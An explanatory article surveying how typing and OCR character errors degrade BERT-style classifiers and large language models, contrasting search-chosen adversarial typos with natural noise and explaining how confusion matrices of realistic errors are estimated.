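# Why adversarial training can leave text models weak against typing and OCR errors

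## What are character-level noise and adversarial training?

Character-level noise is unintended change to single characters in a text, in which a letter is dropped, added, replaced or swapped with its neighbour. People make such errors when they type. Optical character recognition (OCR) engines, which turn images of printed or handwritten pages into text, make them when they misread a letter. Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network more robust to small changes in its input. During training, a search finds a small change that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network then learns from the changed input paired with the right answer.

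*Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) argues that adversarial training gives text models limited protection against OCR errors. One might expect it to protect them against typos, since a typo is a small change to the input. To judge the paper's argument, one has to know how a text classifier gets from letters to an answer, because a wrong letter does its damage at the first step.

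### From characters to a label

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed number of categories. For example, a shop might use one to sort phone reviews into positive and negative, and a customer might write "I admire the robustness of this phone". The classifier receives this review as a string of characters. Its first component, the tokenizer, splits the string into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary that the developers fixed beforehand. The model in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

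BERT's tokenizer uses WordPiece, which *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes precisely. The tokenizer splits text at spaces and punctuation marks. Within each word, it takes the longest beginning that is in the vocabulary, then repeats this on the remainder until it reaches the end of the word. Pieces that don't begin a word start with "##", so "robustness" becomes "robust" and "##ness". If no piece fits at some point, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token, and the rest of the model receives no information about its spelling.

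After this step, the model works only with tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version). The model adds a vector for the token's position in the sequence and another for which of two joined texts it belongs to. Twelve layers then mix these vectors, so the vector for "robust" also comes to depend on "admire" and "phone". BERT puts a special classification token at the start of every input, and a small output layer uses that token's final vector to compute a probability for each label. For the phone review, the probability of "positive" should be close to 1.

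Nothing in this pipeline compares spellings, so a typo that a person would read past can give the model a different sequence of tokens. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) includes the example of "robustnesss", with a third s, which becomes "robust", "##ness", "##s". The two informative pieces survive there, but when "inspire" is misspelled as "inspird", BERT's tokenizer splits it into "ins", "##pi" and "##rd", none of which relates to inspiring. Splitting a word into different pieces after a character changes is called re-segmentation. It also makes the input longer. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), simulated typing errors in a set of film-review sentences increased BERT's average input length by 29.8% at a typo rate of 40%, the highest rate tested.

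Three models recur in the research. BERT learned general patterns of English by filling in hidden words (its developers masked 15% of the tokens in each sequence). To become a classifier, it needs only one added output layer and a short round of training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) is essentially BERT trained longer and on ten times as much text, about 160 gigabytes rather than 16, with a larger vocabulary that can encode any string and so needs no "unknown" token. DeBERTa (2020) gives every word two vectors, one for its content and one for its position. Its later version, DeBERTaV3 (2021), learned instead by detecting which tokens in a text are replacements.

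These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but people still build on them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists classifiers of this type among the current options for software that needs a decision in tens of milliseconds, where a large language model may take seconds. Large language models also have the problem of how text is split into tokens. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) note that a vocabulary usually allows many ways of splitting the same string, of which the tokenizer returns one. They also found that large models learn, in part, to treat different splits of a string alike, so findings about BERT may apply less strongly to large models.

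### Edits and edit distance

Four operations on single characters account for most errors within a word. In the word "robust", an insertion gives "robusst", a deletion gives "robst", a substitution gives "robist" (the i is next to the u on the keyboard), and a swap of neighbouring letters gives "robsut".

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of such operations that turns one into the other. The standard version, the Levenshtein distance, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions and counts each as one edit. It doesn't count a swap as a single edit, so "robsut" is at distance 2 from "robust", while the other three misspellings are at distance 1. A common variant, the Damerau–Levenshtein distance, also counts a swap as one edit. The choice matters because fast typists often swap letters, and a method that allows one edit under the standard definition excludes these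 errors.

Edit distance also doesn't measure how likely an error is. "Robist" and "robzst" are both one substitution away from "robust", but a typist aiming for u will hit i far more often than z. Much of the dispute over adversarial training is about whether the training accounts for this difference.

### How to read the scores

Accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier labels correctly. It is a poor measure of performance when one label is rare. In one task, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model could spot parallelism (phrases in a sentence sharing one grammatical structure) in sentences from primary-school essays. Only 48 of the 2,063 test sentences had it, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 97.7% of the time without finding any of them.

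For this reason they report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are positive, and recall is the share of positive sentences that the model flags. On clean text their fine-tuned BERT reached a precision of 0.720 and a recall of 0.750. With 48 positives, that means it flagged 50 sentences, 36 of them correctly, and missed 12 positives. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.735 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a model that flags everything or almost nothing gets a low F1. This BERT's accuracy is 98.7%, only about one point above the useless program. Because there are so few positives, finding one more or one fewer changes recall by about two points, so small differences in F1 on such a test are unreliable.

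Attack success rate, used in experiments with an adversary, is the share of correctly handled inputs for which a search finds a change that makes the model fail. If a model labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and the search breaks 45 of those, the rate is 50%, and the model still labels 45 texts correctly under attack. A longer search, or one allowed more edits, will produce a higher rate against the same classifier, so two rates can be compared only if the searches were the same.

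Character error rate measures errors in the input text and does not directly measure the classifier's performance. *Stringalign* (2026) defines it as the number of character edits between the recognised text and the true text, divided by the length of the true text. If an OCR engine returns "robustnesss" for "robustness", the rate is 10%, because the two differ by one edit and the true word has ten characters. The rate can exceed 100% when the engine returns much more text than the page contains, as *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) notes.

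People who transcribe handwriting consider a character error rate below 5% very good and one above 10% poor, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025). That scale suits human readers, but it overstates a transcript's quality for a model that works on tokens, since one wrong character can spoil a word. At a 5% rate, a five-letter word would come through intact only 77% of the time if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which spares some words, but a "very good" transcript may still contain many words that the tokenizer splits differently from their correct spellings.

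### Accidents and attacks

Ordinary character errors arise independently of the classifier. For example, a typist hits the wrong key, or an OCR engine mistakes a handwritten o for an a and reads "dog" as "dag". How often each error occurs depends on the input channel, the route by which text reaches the model. Typists tend to hit neighbouring keys, while OCR engines tend to confuse characters with similar shapes.

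An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model answers wrongly but a person would not. A search with some access to the model finds these changes, selecting them by how much they harm the model's answers, regardless of how often they occur in real text.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), a comparison of two algorithms for training networks, includes a benchmark of character-level noise, with random swaps, dropped letters, added letters and neighbouring-key slips. Every model is tested on the same corrupted text. An adversarial test would instead generate new errors for each model, chosen to exploit that model's weaknesses.

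The same misspelling can be natural noise or an adversarial example. "Inspird" could come from a tired typist or from a program. Sun and colleagues restricted their program to plausible keyboard slips, but let it choose which word to misspell based on how strongly the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, depended on each word. The loss depended heavily on "inspire". When they instead misspelled the word that mattered least, they got "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", which looks odd to any human reader but did not change BERT's answer. All of these typos are possible, and the search changes which ones the model is given.

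Adversarial training runs a search of this kind during training. The developer first defines an allowed set of changed versions of each text, for instance every version that differs from the original by one character. For each training example, the search finds, exactly or approximately, the version in that set with the highest loss, and the model trains on it with the original label. The search has to be repeated as the model changes, because the worst-case version changes too. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) describes the procedure in these terms and adds a complication specific to language. In an image, the search can add a small number to each pixel, but it can't add 0.01 to the letter b. Many methods for text therefore add the numbers to the embeddings instead, which is called embedding-space training. Others choose among actual respellings or replacement words.

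### The claim and its two halves

Xu and colleagues say that adversarial training "searches for weak spots of neural networks" and improves robustness in general. They object that an adversarial attack "does not consider the distribution of OCR errors", so the samples it generates are not close to real OCR transcripts and training on them is less effective. They offer this as a reason for simulating OCR errors instead, before presenting any experiment. Adversarial training still helped in their own tests, where an adversarially trained model beat the plain one on most of the OCR scores.

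The two wordings suggest two different faults. One is that the set of changes the search is allowed to make may not include the errors that occur in real text. If the search can only replace words with synonyms, it will never turn "dog" into "dag", so training will never include that error, however long it runs. The same could happen in embedding-space training if a misspelling moves the embeddings further than the added numbers do.

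The other fault is that adversarial training may give common errors too little weight. Suppose the allowed set contains every single-character change to "dog", including "dag". The search picks the most harmful member, which may be "dqg", a string that no OCR engine is likely to produce. If the model gets the most harmful member right, it gets all the others right too, including "dag", and their frequencies do not matter. But if training stops before the model reaches that state, and it still fails on some members, it matters a great deal whether those are common errors or strings that nobody types.

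## How much do typos and OCR errors hurt BERT and later models?

Ordinary errors would hardly justify special training if they lowered a model's accuracy by only a point or two. Measured losses range from nothing to most of a model's score. Much of that spread comes from how experimenters chose the errors, and the task and the share of misspelled words explain much of the rest.

### Typos that a program picks

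In 2020 Sun and colleagues tested the smaller version of BERT on two tasks. The first was sentiment classification on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews that people had labelled positive or negative. The second was question answering on SQuAD, where the model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question.

Their program could make six kinds of typo. Four are typing slips: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping neighbouring letters, and hitting a nearby key instead ("own" becomes "9wn"). The other two are misspellings by sound, such as "agg" for "egg", and replacements from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings.

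For each sentence, the program computes the gradient of the loss for every token, which measures how sharply the loss would change if the model's vector for that token changed a little. It generates typos for the word containing the token with the largest gradient, then runs BERT on the sentence once for each typo. If any typo flips the answer, the program stops and counts the sentence as a failure. Otherwise, it keeps the most damaging typo and repeats the process until it reaches its limit on typos. Sun and colleagues also ran the program on the words with the smallest gradient and on randomly chosen words. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in per cent, on the 872 sentences of the development set.

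| Typos allowed per sentence | High-gradient words | Low-gradient words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 2 | 62.3 | 90.4 | 80.6 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

A single typo in a high-gradient word lowers accuracy by about 24 points, compared with about one point for a typo in a low-gradient word. The 69.0 is slightly uncertain because another table in the paper gives 70.3 for the same condition, which fits the 22.6-point drop reported in the paper's text. The high-gradient column levels off near 50%, which is chance, because after a few typos the program keeps returning to words it has already misspelled.

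The random column overstates the harm from everyday typing. The program picks a word at random, but then tries many typos in that word and records a failure if any of them works. Suppose a word has twenty plausible misspellings and only one flips BERT's answer. The program counts that sentence as broken, whereas a typist who makes one of the twenty by chance would break it one time in twenty. This selection explains why accuracy falls to 39.3% with ten typos, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Errors unrelated to the classifier would normally, at worst, destroy the information in the sentence and leave the model guessing. All three columns therefore show a worst case within realistic edits. The failure rate under ordinary typing must be lower, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

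Hitting a wrong key did the most harm and adding a character did the least, since a misspelling like "applee" still begins with a token that BERT knows.

Typos hurt question answering more. Sun and colleagues put one typo into the question and left the passage unchanged. Exact match, the share of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer, fell from 80.4% to 23.6% when the typo was in a high-gradient word, 35.6% when it was in a random word, and 41.8% when it was in a low-gradient word, one that hardly mattered to the model. A search for damaging typos can easily lower exact match, though, because an answer fails if it gains or loses a single word. The F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap, fell less, from 88.2 to 45.9, 60.5 and 67.6 respectively.

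Sun and colleagues favour re-segmentation as the explanation, as in the case of "inspird". To test it, they trained two classifiers of an older type that doesn't use subword tokens. Both were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, and used GloVe, a published set of vectors with one vector for each whole word. One also had vectors for short sequences of letters. On clean text the classifiers scored 85.4% and 85.7%, well behind BERT. With one high-gradient typo they scored 79.0% and 79.8%, ahead of BERT's 70.3%, and with five typos they stayed near 76% while BERT fell to 53.6%.

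This comparison favours the older models, because the program chose every typo by its effect on BERT and the experimenters then tested the two recurrent networks on the same sentences. A search against the recurrent networks would have found their weak spots. The comparison therefore suggests that many of the typos that break BERT exploit a weakness specific to BERT. It gives little evidence that letter-level information helps, since the classifier that had it led by 0.3 points on clean text and by 0.6 to 0.8 points with one or five typos.

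In the last experiment, ten people had three seconds per sentence to spot whether it contained a typo, with 100 sentences per condition. With one typo per sentence, they noticed it in about 16 sentences when it was in a high-gradient word and in about 20 when it was in a low-gradient or random word. With up to five typos, the counts were 19 for high-gradient words, 41 for low-gradient words and 46 for random words. Sun and colleagues conclude that people notice typos in short, common words such as "it", while BERT is hurt by typos in informative words. The five-typo result probably exaggerates the contrast. The program stops adding typos once BERT's answer flips, so many of the high-gradient sentences would have had only one or two, while low-gradient sentences would usually have had all five. The experiment shows that the damaging typos are easy to overlook in three seconds. People probably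 still read the sentences correctly, but the experiment didn't check this, because nobody asked them whether the reviews were positive.

### Typos at random

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, set out to measure how typos affect BERT in the average case. They were building a WhatsApp dialogue system to screen applicants for manual jobs, and the applicants made many typos. In every text, they replaced a fixed share of the characters, chosen at random, with neighbouring keys. The share was between 2.5% and 22.5%. They did this to the whole dataset before splitting it, so BERT met the same rate of errors in fine-tuning as in the test. Any remaining drop in performance is therefore one that fine-tuning on similar errors did not remove.

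They used two sentiment tasks, IMDB (long film reviews) and SST-2 (the two-label version of SST), and STS-B, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. The sentiment tasks are scored by F1, and STS-B by correlation with human ratings. In a follow-up a year later, also called *Noisy Text Data*, Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) repeated these tests with the same kind of noise. Both papers' results for BERT are as follows.

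| Test and source | No errors | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Kumar and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| IMDB, Bagla and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| SST-2, Kumar and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| SST-2, Bagla and colleagues | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| STS-B, Kumar and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| STS-B, Bagla and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

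The two papers report roughly similar results on sentence similarity but very different ones on sentiment. At a 10% error rate, the film-review score is 0.62 in one and 0.88 in the other. Neither paper explains the gap, but the higher scores are easier to believe. Guessing on a balanced two-way task scores about 0.5, and a classifier fine-tuned on equally noisy reviews should do at least as well. The first paper's BERT fell to 0.41 at the highest error rate, which suggests that something went wrong in fine-tuning. Long reviews are also plausibly less affected by errors because they repeat their opinion many times, so a few intact words are enough. Sentence similarity lacks this repetition, since the model must compare the meanings of two short sentences.

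These error rates are also high, since errors in 10% of characters affect about 41% of five-letter words. Kumar and colleagues also blame re-segmentation, and they tried feeding BERT whole words or fixed-length letter sequences instead of WordPiece tokens. Both did worse, with STS-B correlations of 0.69 for whole words and 0.73 for letter sequences even on clean text, because most such strings are missing from BERT's vocabulary and were all replaced with the "unknown" token.

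Bagla and colleagues extended the test to other models of BERT's generation and to more tasks. Performance fell for every model and task as the error rate rose, but RoBERTa usually held up best. With a quarter of the characters wrong, RoBERTa's F1 on a later version of SQuAD fell from 82.4 to 48.2, while BERT's fell from 71.8 to 33.0. On SST-2 at the same error rate, BERT scored slightly higher than RoBERTa (0.746 to 0.733). The researchers leave open why RoBERTa is usually more robust.

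The gap between random and chosen errors is clearest in question answering. When Bagla and colleagues replaced 5% of characters, BERT's F1 dropped by 7 points. When Sun and colleagues used a search to choose a single typo in a random word of the question, F1 dropped by 28 points. The two tests used different versions of SQuAD, and only Bagla and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on errors, so the four-to-one ratio is rough.

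*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison for models that generate text, using Wikipedia passages and six small models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. A gradient-based search replaced tokens with those that raised the loss most, while a control put random tokens in the same positions. The search did more harm in all six models. In a separate test with 30% of characters hit, random replacements changed GPT-2's output somewhat more than neighbouring-key typos did (0.88 against 0.80, on a scale where 1 means a completely different text).

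### Large language models and typed errors

Large language models learn from far more text than BERT did, typos included, and often do a task from instructions alone, without fine-tuning. One might therefore expect misspellings to hurt them less. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) found some support for this in Bangla event detection, the task of recognising which kind of event a text reports. It tested both kinds of model on text with spelling errors and with speech recognition errors. Two large models of BERT's type, fine-tuned on clean news, lost 14.6 and 11.4 points of F1 on average. The large language models lost less, although their scores on clean text were lower.

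*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of typing errors so far. It uses MulTypo, a program that imitates human typing errors on the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. MulTypo is more likely to put errors in longer words and later in a word. It makes the same four kinds of error as the BERT search, but it swaps two letters only if different hands would type them, since such swaps happen when the two hands mistime their keystrokes. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words. The researchers asked at least fifteen people per language whether corrupted sentences looked natural. English speakers accepted on average 10 of 15 sentences from MulTypo, and fewer than 5 of 15 from a program that made the same kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard layout. Arabic was an exception,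 with no significant difference between the two programs.

They then tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on five tasks, with typos in 10%, 40% and 70% of words. Scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly fell, with almost no change for the Qwen models at the 10% rate. The same models' reading comprehension scores fell from just over 50 to about 45. School mathematics scores fell furthest under heavy noise, from about 40 to about 27 for Qwen at the 70% rate. Worked examples in the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and noisy text. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, also raised clean scores but left the models at least as sensitive to typos as before.

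The results for model size are mixed. At the 10% rate, the small, medium and large Gemma models lost 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% of their clean scores, and the OLMo models showed a similar trend. The Qwen models showed no trend, losing 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%. Language made as much difference as size. At the same rate, the Gemma models' average score rose slightly in English, from 56.4 to 57.5, but fell 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali.

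Zhao and colleagues also compared kinds of typo, and this is their most relevant result for the dispute about adversarial training. They gave one Gemma model realistic typos from MulTypo and, at the same rate, typos from the program that ignores the keyboard. In mathematics, with 70% of words hit, the model scored 38.8 with the realistic typos and 12.0 with the others. In reading comprehension the scores were 61.9 and 56.2. They suggest, but did not test directly, that the model had seen many human typos in its training text and few random ones. If so, many of the strings tried in a search for weak spots will be ones that few people type.

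*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compared typed and dictated input on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using six English benchmarks that covered school mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Six rules each introduced one type of typo into a fixed share of words. Eleven other rules imitated what a speech system might pass on, including filler words, conversational rewording, and the tidied-up text that some dictation tools produce. A language model created the spoken versions by rewriting the written questions, so they have the style of speech but no misheard words.

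Typing errors lowered scores by an average of 3% relative to the clean score, and the main spoken versions lowered them by 9.7%. Among the typing errors, a random letter reduced the score most (5.9%), followed by a neighbouring key (5.0%), swapped letters (2.8%), an extra key hit along with the right one (2.1%), a doubled letter (1.4%) and a missing space (0.9%). The neighbouring key is a more realistic error than the random letter, but the difference between them in raw accuracy averaged only half a point. The speech penalty came mostly from restructuring. Compressing the question into a terse textbook style lowered the score by 24.1%, while swapping words for others that sound the same had almost no effect. The gap between typing and speech appeared only when the model had to work out and write an answer, not on multiple-choice questions.

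Hu and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words from 6% to 100%. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell. When every word had one, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 30 to 40 points lower. Errors did more harm when they were concentrated in fewer words. Three edits in each of 20% of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as one edit in each of 50%, because a model can work out a word with one wrong letter from context but often can't do so with three. The kind of edit mattered even more. When 15.7% of the characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4.

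The flat stretch up to 12% fits the English results of Zhao and colleagues fairly well. With typos in 10% of words, their models lost 0 to about 6% in English, and the larger average losses came from other languages. Both groups also kept typos out of the numbers in the questions, and that choice matters.

### Do stronger models suffer less?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. In 10% of words, they either replaced one character with a neighbouring key or swapped two letters. They then tested open models and two OpenAI models on four benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, everyday physical reasoning, choosing how a scene continues, and GSM8K. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. "Reasoning" means the model works through a problem at length before it answers.

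| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 loses about a tenth of its clean score to wrong-key typos, and the four small models lose between 15% and 21%. The stronger model does better, but its loss is still far larger than Hu and colleagues found for much weaker models at a similar error rate.

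Typos in numbers explain part of this. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the failures on GSM8K to numeric tokens, which suggests that their typos reached the digits. If "16 eggs" becomes "61 eggs", no reader can recover the original problem, so a wrong answer isn't evidence about the model's robustness. Their results for swapped letters fit this reading. Every small model handled swaps slightly better than wrong keys on the yes-or-no questions, but much worse on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 fell from 69.8% to 42.0% with swaps and to 51.8% with wrong keys. Hu and colleagues, who kept typos out of numbers, found swaps to be the milder error.

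Digits can't fully explain the loss, since Llama also lost 17 points on the physical-reasoning questions with wrong-key errors. But the size of the loss varies widely within the paper. For the same model, benchmark and error rate, accuracy fell by 18 points in the main test, 5 points in a control experiment with 500 questions (69.4% to 64.2%), and 38 points in another with 100 questions (80% to 42%). The results differ so much between samples that it is unwise to treat the GPT-5.4 figures as precise, although the direction is plausible.

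The two groups also report opposite effects of reasoning. In the test by Hu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 6.8 points to wrong keys with reasoning off and 1.8 with it on. For random letters, the loss fell from 7.3 points to nothing measurable. In the table above, GPT-5.4 loses 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off. The Qwen3 result comes from one model on 164 mathematics problems with intact numbers, about the best case for a model that can restate a garbled question and then solve it. The GPT-5.4 result averages over four benchmarks, most of them not mathematical. Each result could be right for its own setting, but no experiment yet varies the two conditions together.

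*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also tested frontier models, using other benchmarks and a wider range of changes. The researchers, most of them at Meta, altered the wording and layout of standard test questions. Experts and a language model then checked whether the altered questions kept everything needed for the answer, and found that they did in 99.8% of the cases they judged. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by roughly 2%. For word-level changes in general (typos, split or merged words, extra spaces), the paper reports the drop from whichever change hurt most, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. This drop was 6.5% for Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5 with its reasoning at the minimum setting. Among open models, it was 9.3%, 8.5% and 7.5% for Qwen 3 at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and 9.4% and 7.1% for Llama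 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion.

An eightfold increase in size thus improved Qwen's result by less than two points. Romanou and colleagues score each model on the kind of change that hurts it most, so their figures overstate the effect of an average change, as the BERT search did on a larger scale. The 2% for typos alone is the better guide to how much careless typing would lower Opus 4.5's score on that exam.

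Other studies find that a model's size is a poor predictor of how much typos hurt it. *LANTERN* (2026) reports a 10.6% drop on MMLU for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, and a 9.8% drop on a multi-step reasoning test for its larger successor, Phi-4. Two Gemma models with 2 billion parameters scored slightly better on a harder exam with typos than without. The paper attributes the Phi models' drops to their training on synthetic and filtered text, where typos are rare. This explanation is a guess from the pattern, though it agrees with the one Zhao and colleagues gave for their random-letter result.

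*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) comes closest to the tasks people once gave BERT. It tests 41 open models on sorting 500 user requests by what the user wants, with no fine-tuning. Of the four everyday changes tested, typos did the most damage. Writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm, and missing punctuation did almost none. Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters, which had the best score on clean requests, lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5 of the same size, so something in the training must account for the difference.

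GPT-5.4 is the newest model from a leading laboratory in any of these comparisons. Stronger models have appeared since, but how much they lose to typos has not been measured. The trend from small to large models, with the exceptions above, suggests that they lose a smaller share of their performance, but nothing in these results indicates that the loss has reached zero.

### Text from OCR engines

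A typist can see and correct a typo, but the OCR text of a scanned receipt often goes straight to a program. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, Anvari (2026) measured how OCR errors affect key-value extraction, which means pulling labelled facts out of a document, such as the date and total on a receipt. Five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters did this task on three sets of documents: 47 forms (FUNSD), 347 receipts with four fields to find (SROIE) and 100 longer receipts (CORD). Each model received every document as a clean transcript made from human annotations and as the output of each of three OCR engines (PaddleOCR, EasyOCR and Tesseract).

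PaddleOCR was the best engine, but its character error rate still averaged 31% on SROIE, 42% on the forms and 48% on CORD. Tesseract's reached 80% on CORD. Much of this error comes from layout, because the engines often return lines in a different order from the reference transcript, and even a transcript with every letter right then needs many edits to match. Anvari's error rates therefore measure the text a plain OCR pipeline passes to a model, and they can't be separated into misread letters and reordered lines.

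The size of the loss depended on the OCR engine. Exact match here is the share of facts for which both the label and the value are right. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the strongest of the five models on clean text, had an exact match of 68.7% on SROIE with the clean transcript, 57.4% with PaddleOCR and about 43% with each of the other engines. On CORD it fell from 87.4% to 48.6%, 27.0% and 14.7% with the three engines. On the forms it fell from 50.4% to 24.8% with PaddleOCR and to 5.8% with EasyOCR. Longer receipts and forms suffer most, because position on the page links a price or an answer to its label, and jumbled lines break that link.

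The models still found the fields in OCR text but got more of their contents wrong. On SROIE, Qwen2.5 recognised 99.5% of the labels from the clean transcript and 99.4% from PaddleOCR's, but its exact match was 11 points lower on PaddleOCR's. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised exact match to 67.2% on PaddleOCR text and 76.8% on clean text, so the gap shrank only from 11 points to 10.

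Within this narrow range of sizes, larger models were not reliably more robust to OCR errors. With PaddleOCR, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model lost 40% of its clean exact match on the forms and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 28%, but on SROIE the smaller model lost 6% and the larger about 10%. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the best model on the clean transcript was no longer the best on an OCR engine's output. For example, Mistral overtook Qwen2.5 on the forms with PaddleOCR.

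Anvari tested no large model, and the evidence for stronger ones is indirect. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) tested how well language models correct OCR text from old newspapers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max reduced the error rate most consistently, so they can evidently work out the intended text despite many of the errors. A smaller model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made the text worse by adding text of its own, raising the character error rate of one engine's output from 3.66% to 4.80%. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) compared models that read the page image directly with pipelines that run an OCR engine first. When blur or snow degraded the image, the proprietary models that read it directly lost the least performance. The pipelines, where even a strong model can use only the engine's output, lost more.

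One receipt in Anvari's collection shows how such a loss can go unnoticed. The receipt was dated 7/6/2016, but PaddleOCR returned "7/0z018", which is obviously wrong, and Qwen2.5 turned that into 7/02/2018. The false date has the right format and a plausible year, and nothing in the output marks it as a guess. By contrast, a person could spot the error in another receipt, where the model copied "YLIVE9 PHARMACY" for "OLIVE9 PHARMACY". Anvari found the false date while inspecting individual outputs and did not count how often such repairs happen.

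## What errors do keyboards and OCR engines make?

Typists and OCR engines make some errors far more often than others. The channel distribution, P(x'|x), gives the probability that an input channel, such as a keyboard or an OCR engine, turns the intended text x into the text x'. A typist might type "dog" correctly 97% of the time, type "dig" once in a few hundred attempts, and almost never type "dqg". For each x, the probabilities of all possible outcomes, including the correct text, add up to 1.

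Nobody can measure this distribution for whole sentences, because almost every sentence is new. Researchers instead estimate it for characters or tokens, usually assuming that errors in each one occur independently of its neighbours. They store the estimates in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each intended character and a column for each character that can appear in its place.

### Estimating a confusion matrix

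Estimating error rates requires both the intended text and the text as typed or as read by the OCR engine. Xu and colleagues paired clean texts with OCR transcripts and compared them token by token. For each pair, a program aligns the two strings using the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions, and puts an empty symbol, ε, opposite any character that has no partner. It then counts how often each intended character came out as each other character, and divides by the number of times the intended character occurred.

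Suppose that an OCR engine reads four words as follows.

| Clean word | Engine's reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| dog | dag | o became a |
| good | good | none |
| robot | robott | ε became t |
| wood | wod | o became ε |

The letter o occurs seven times in the clean words. It came out as o five times, as a once and as nothing once, so P(o|o) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71, P(a|o) = 1/7 ≈ 0.14 and P(ε|o) = 1/7 ≈ 0.14. For insertions, the divisor is the number of places where an extra letter could appear, either before a word or after any of its letters. The four words have 4 + 5 + 6 + 5 = 20 such places, and a t appeared in one of them, so P(t|ε) = 1/20 = 0.05.

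The matrix gives a probability for any misreading of a word. For "dog" to become "dag", the d and the g must be read correctly (probability 1 each in this sample), the o must become an a (1/7), and no letter may be inserted in any of the four gaps before, between and after the letters (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). The product is about 0.12. The probability of "dqg" is zero, because the sample contains no o that was read as q. A zero from a four-word sample means little, and even a matrix built from a large sample is unreliable for rare confusions.

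This method handles swapped letters badly. When "robust" becomes "robsut", the shortest alignment has two edits. It either substitutes s for u and u for s, or inserts one s and deletes another. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, a study of OCR errors, Nguyen and Zang (2026) choose substitutions when alignments tie. The row for u then gains a count for s, although the two keys are far apart and the typist only pressed two correct keys in the wrong order.

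A program that changes characters uniformly at random has a flat confusion matrix. If it replaces 5% of letters, it turns a given letter into each of the 25 others with a probability of 0.2%. Such programs are easy to write, and researchers often use them as a stand-in for real errors or as a baseline.

### Typing errors

Most typing errors are slips of the fingers, such as hitting a neighbouring key or doubling, missing or swapping letters. Others come from not knowing the spelling. These tend to follow the sound of the word, like "agg" for "egg" in the BERT experiments, so keyboard distance doesn't predict them.

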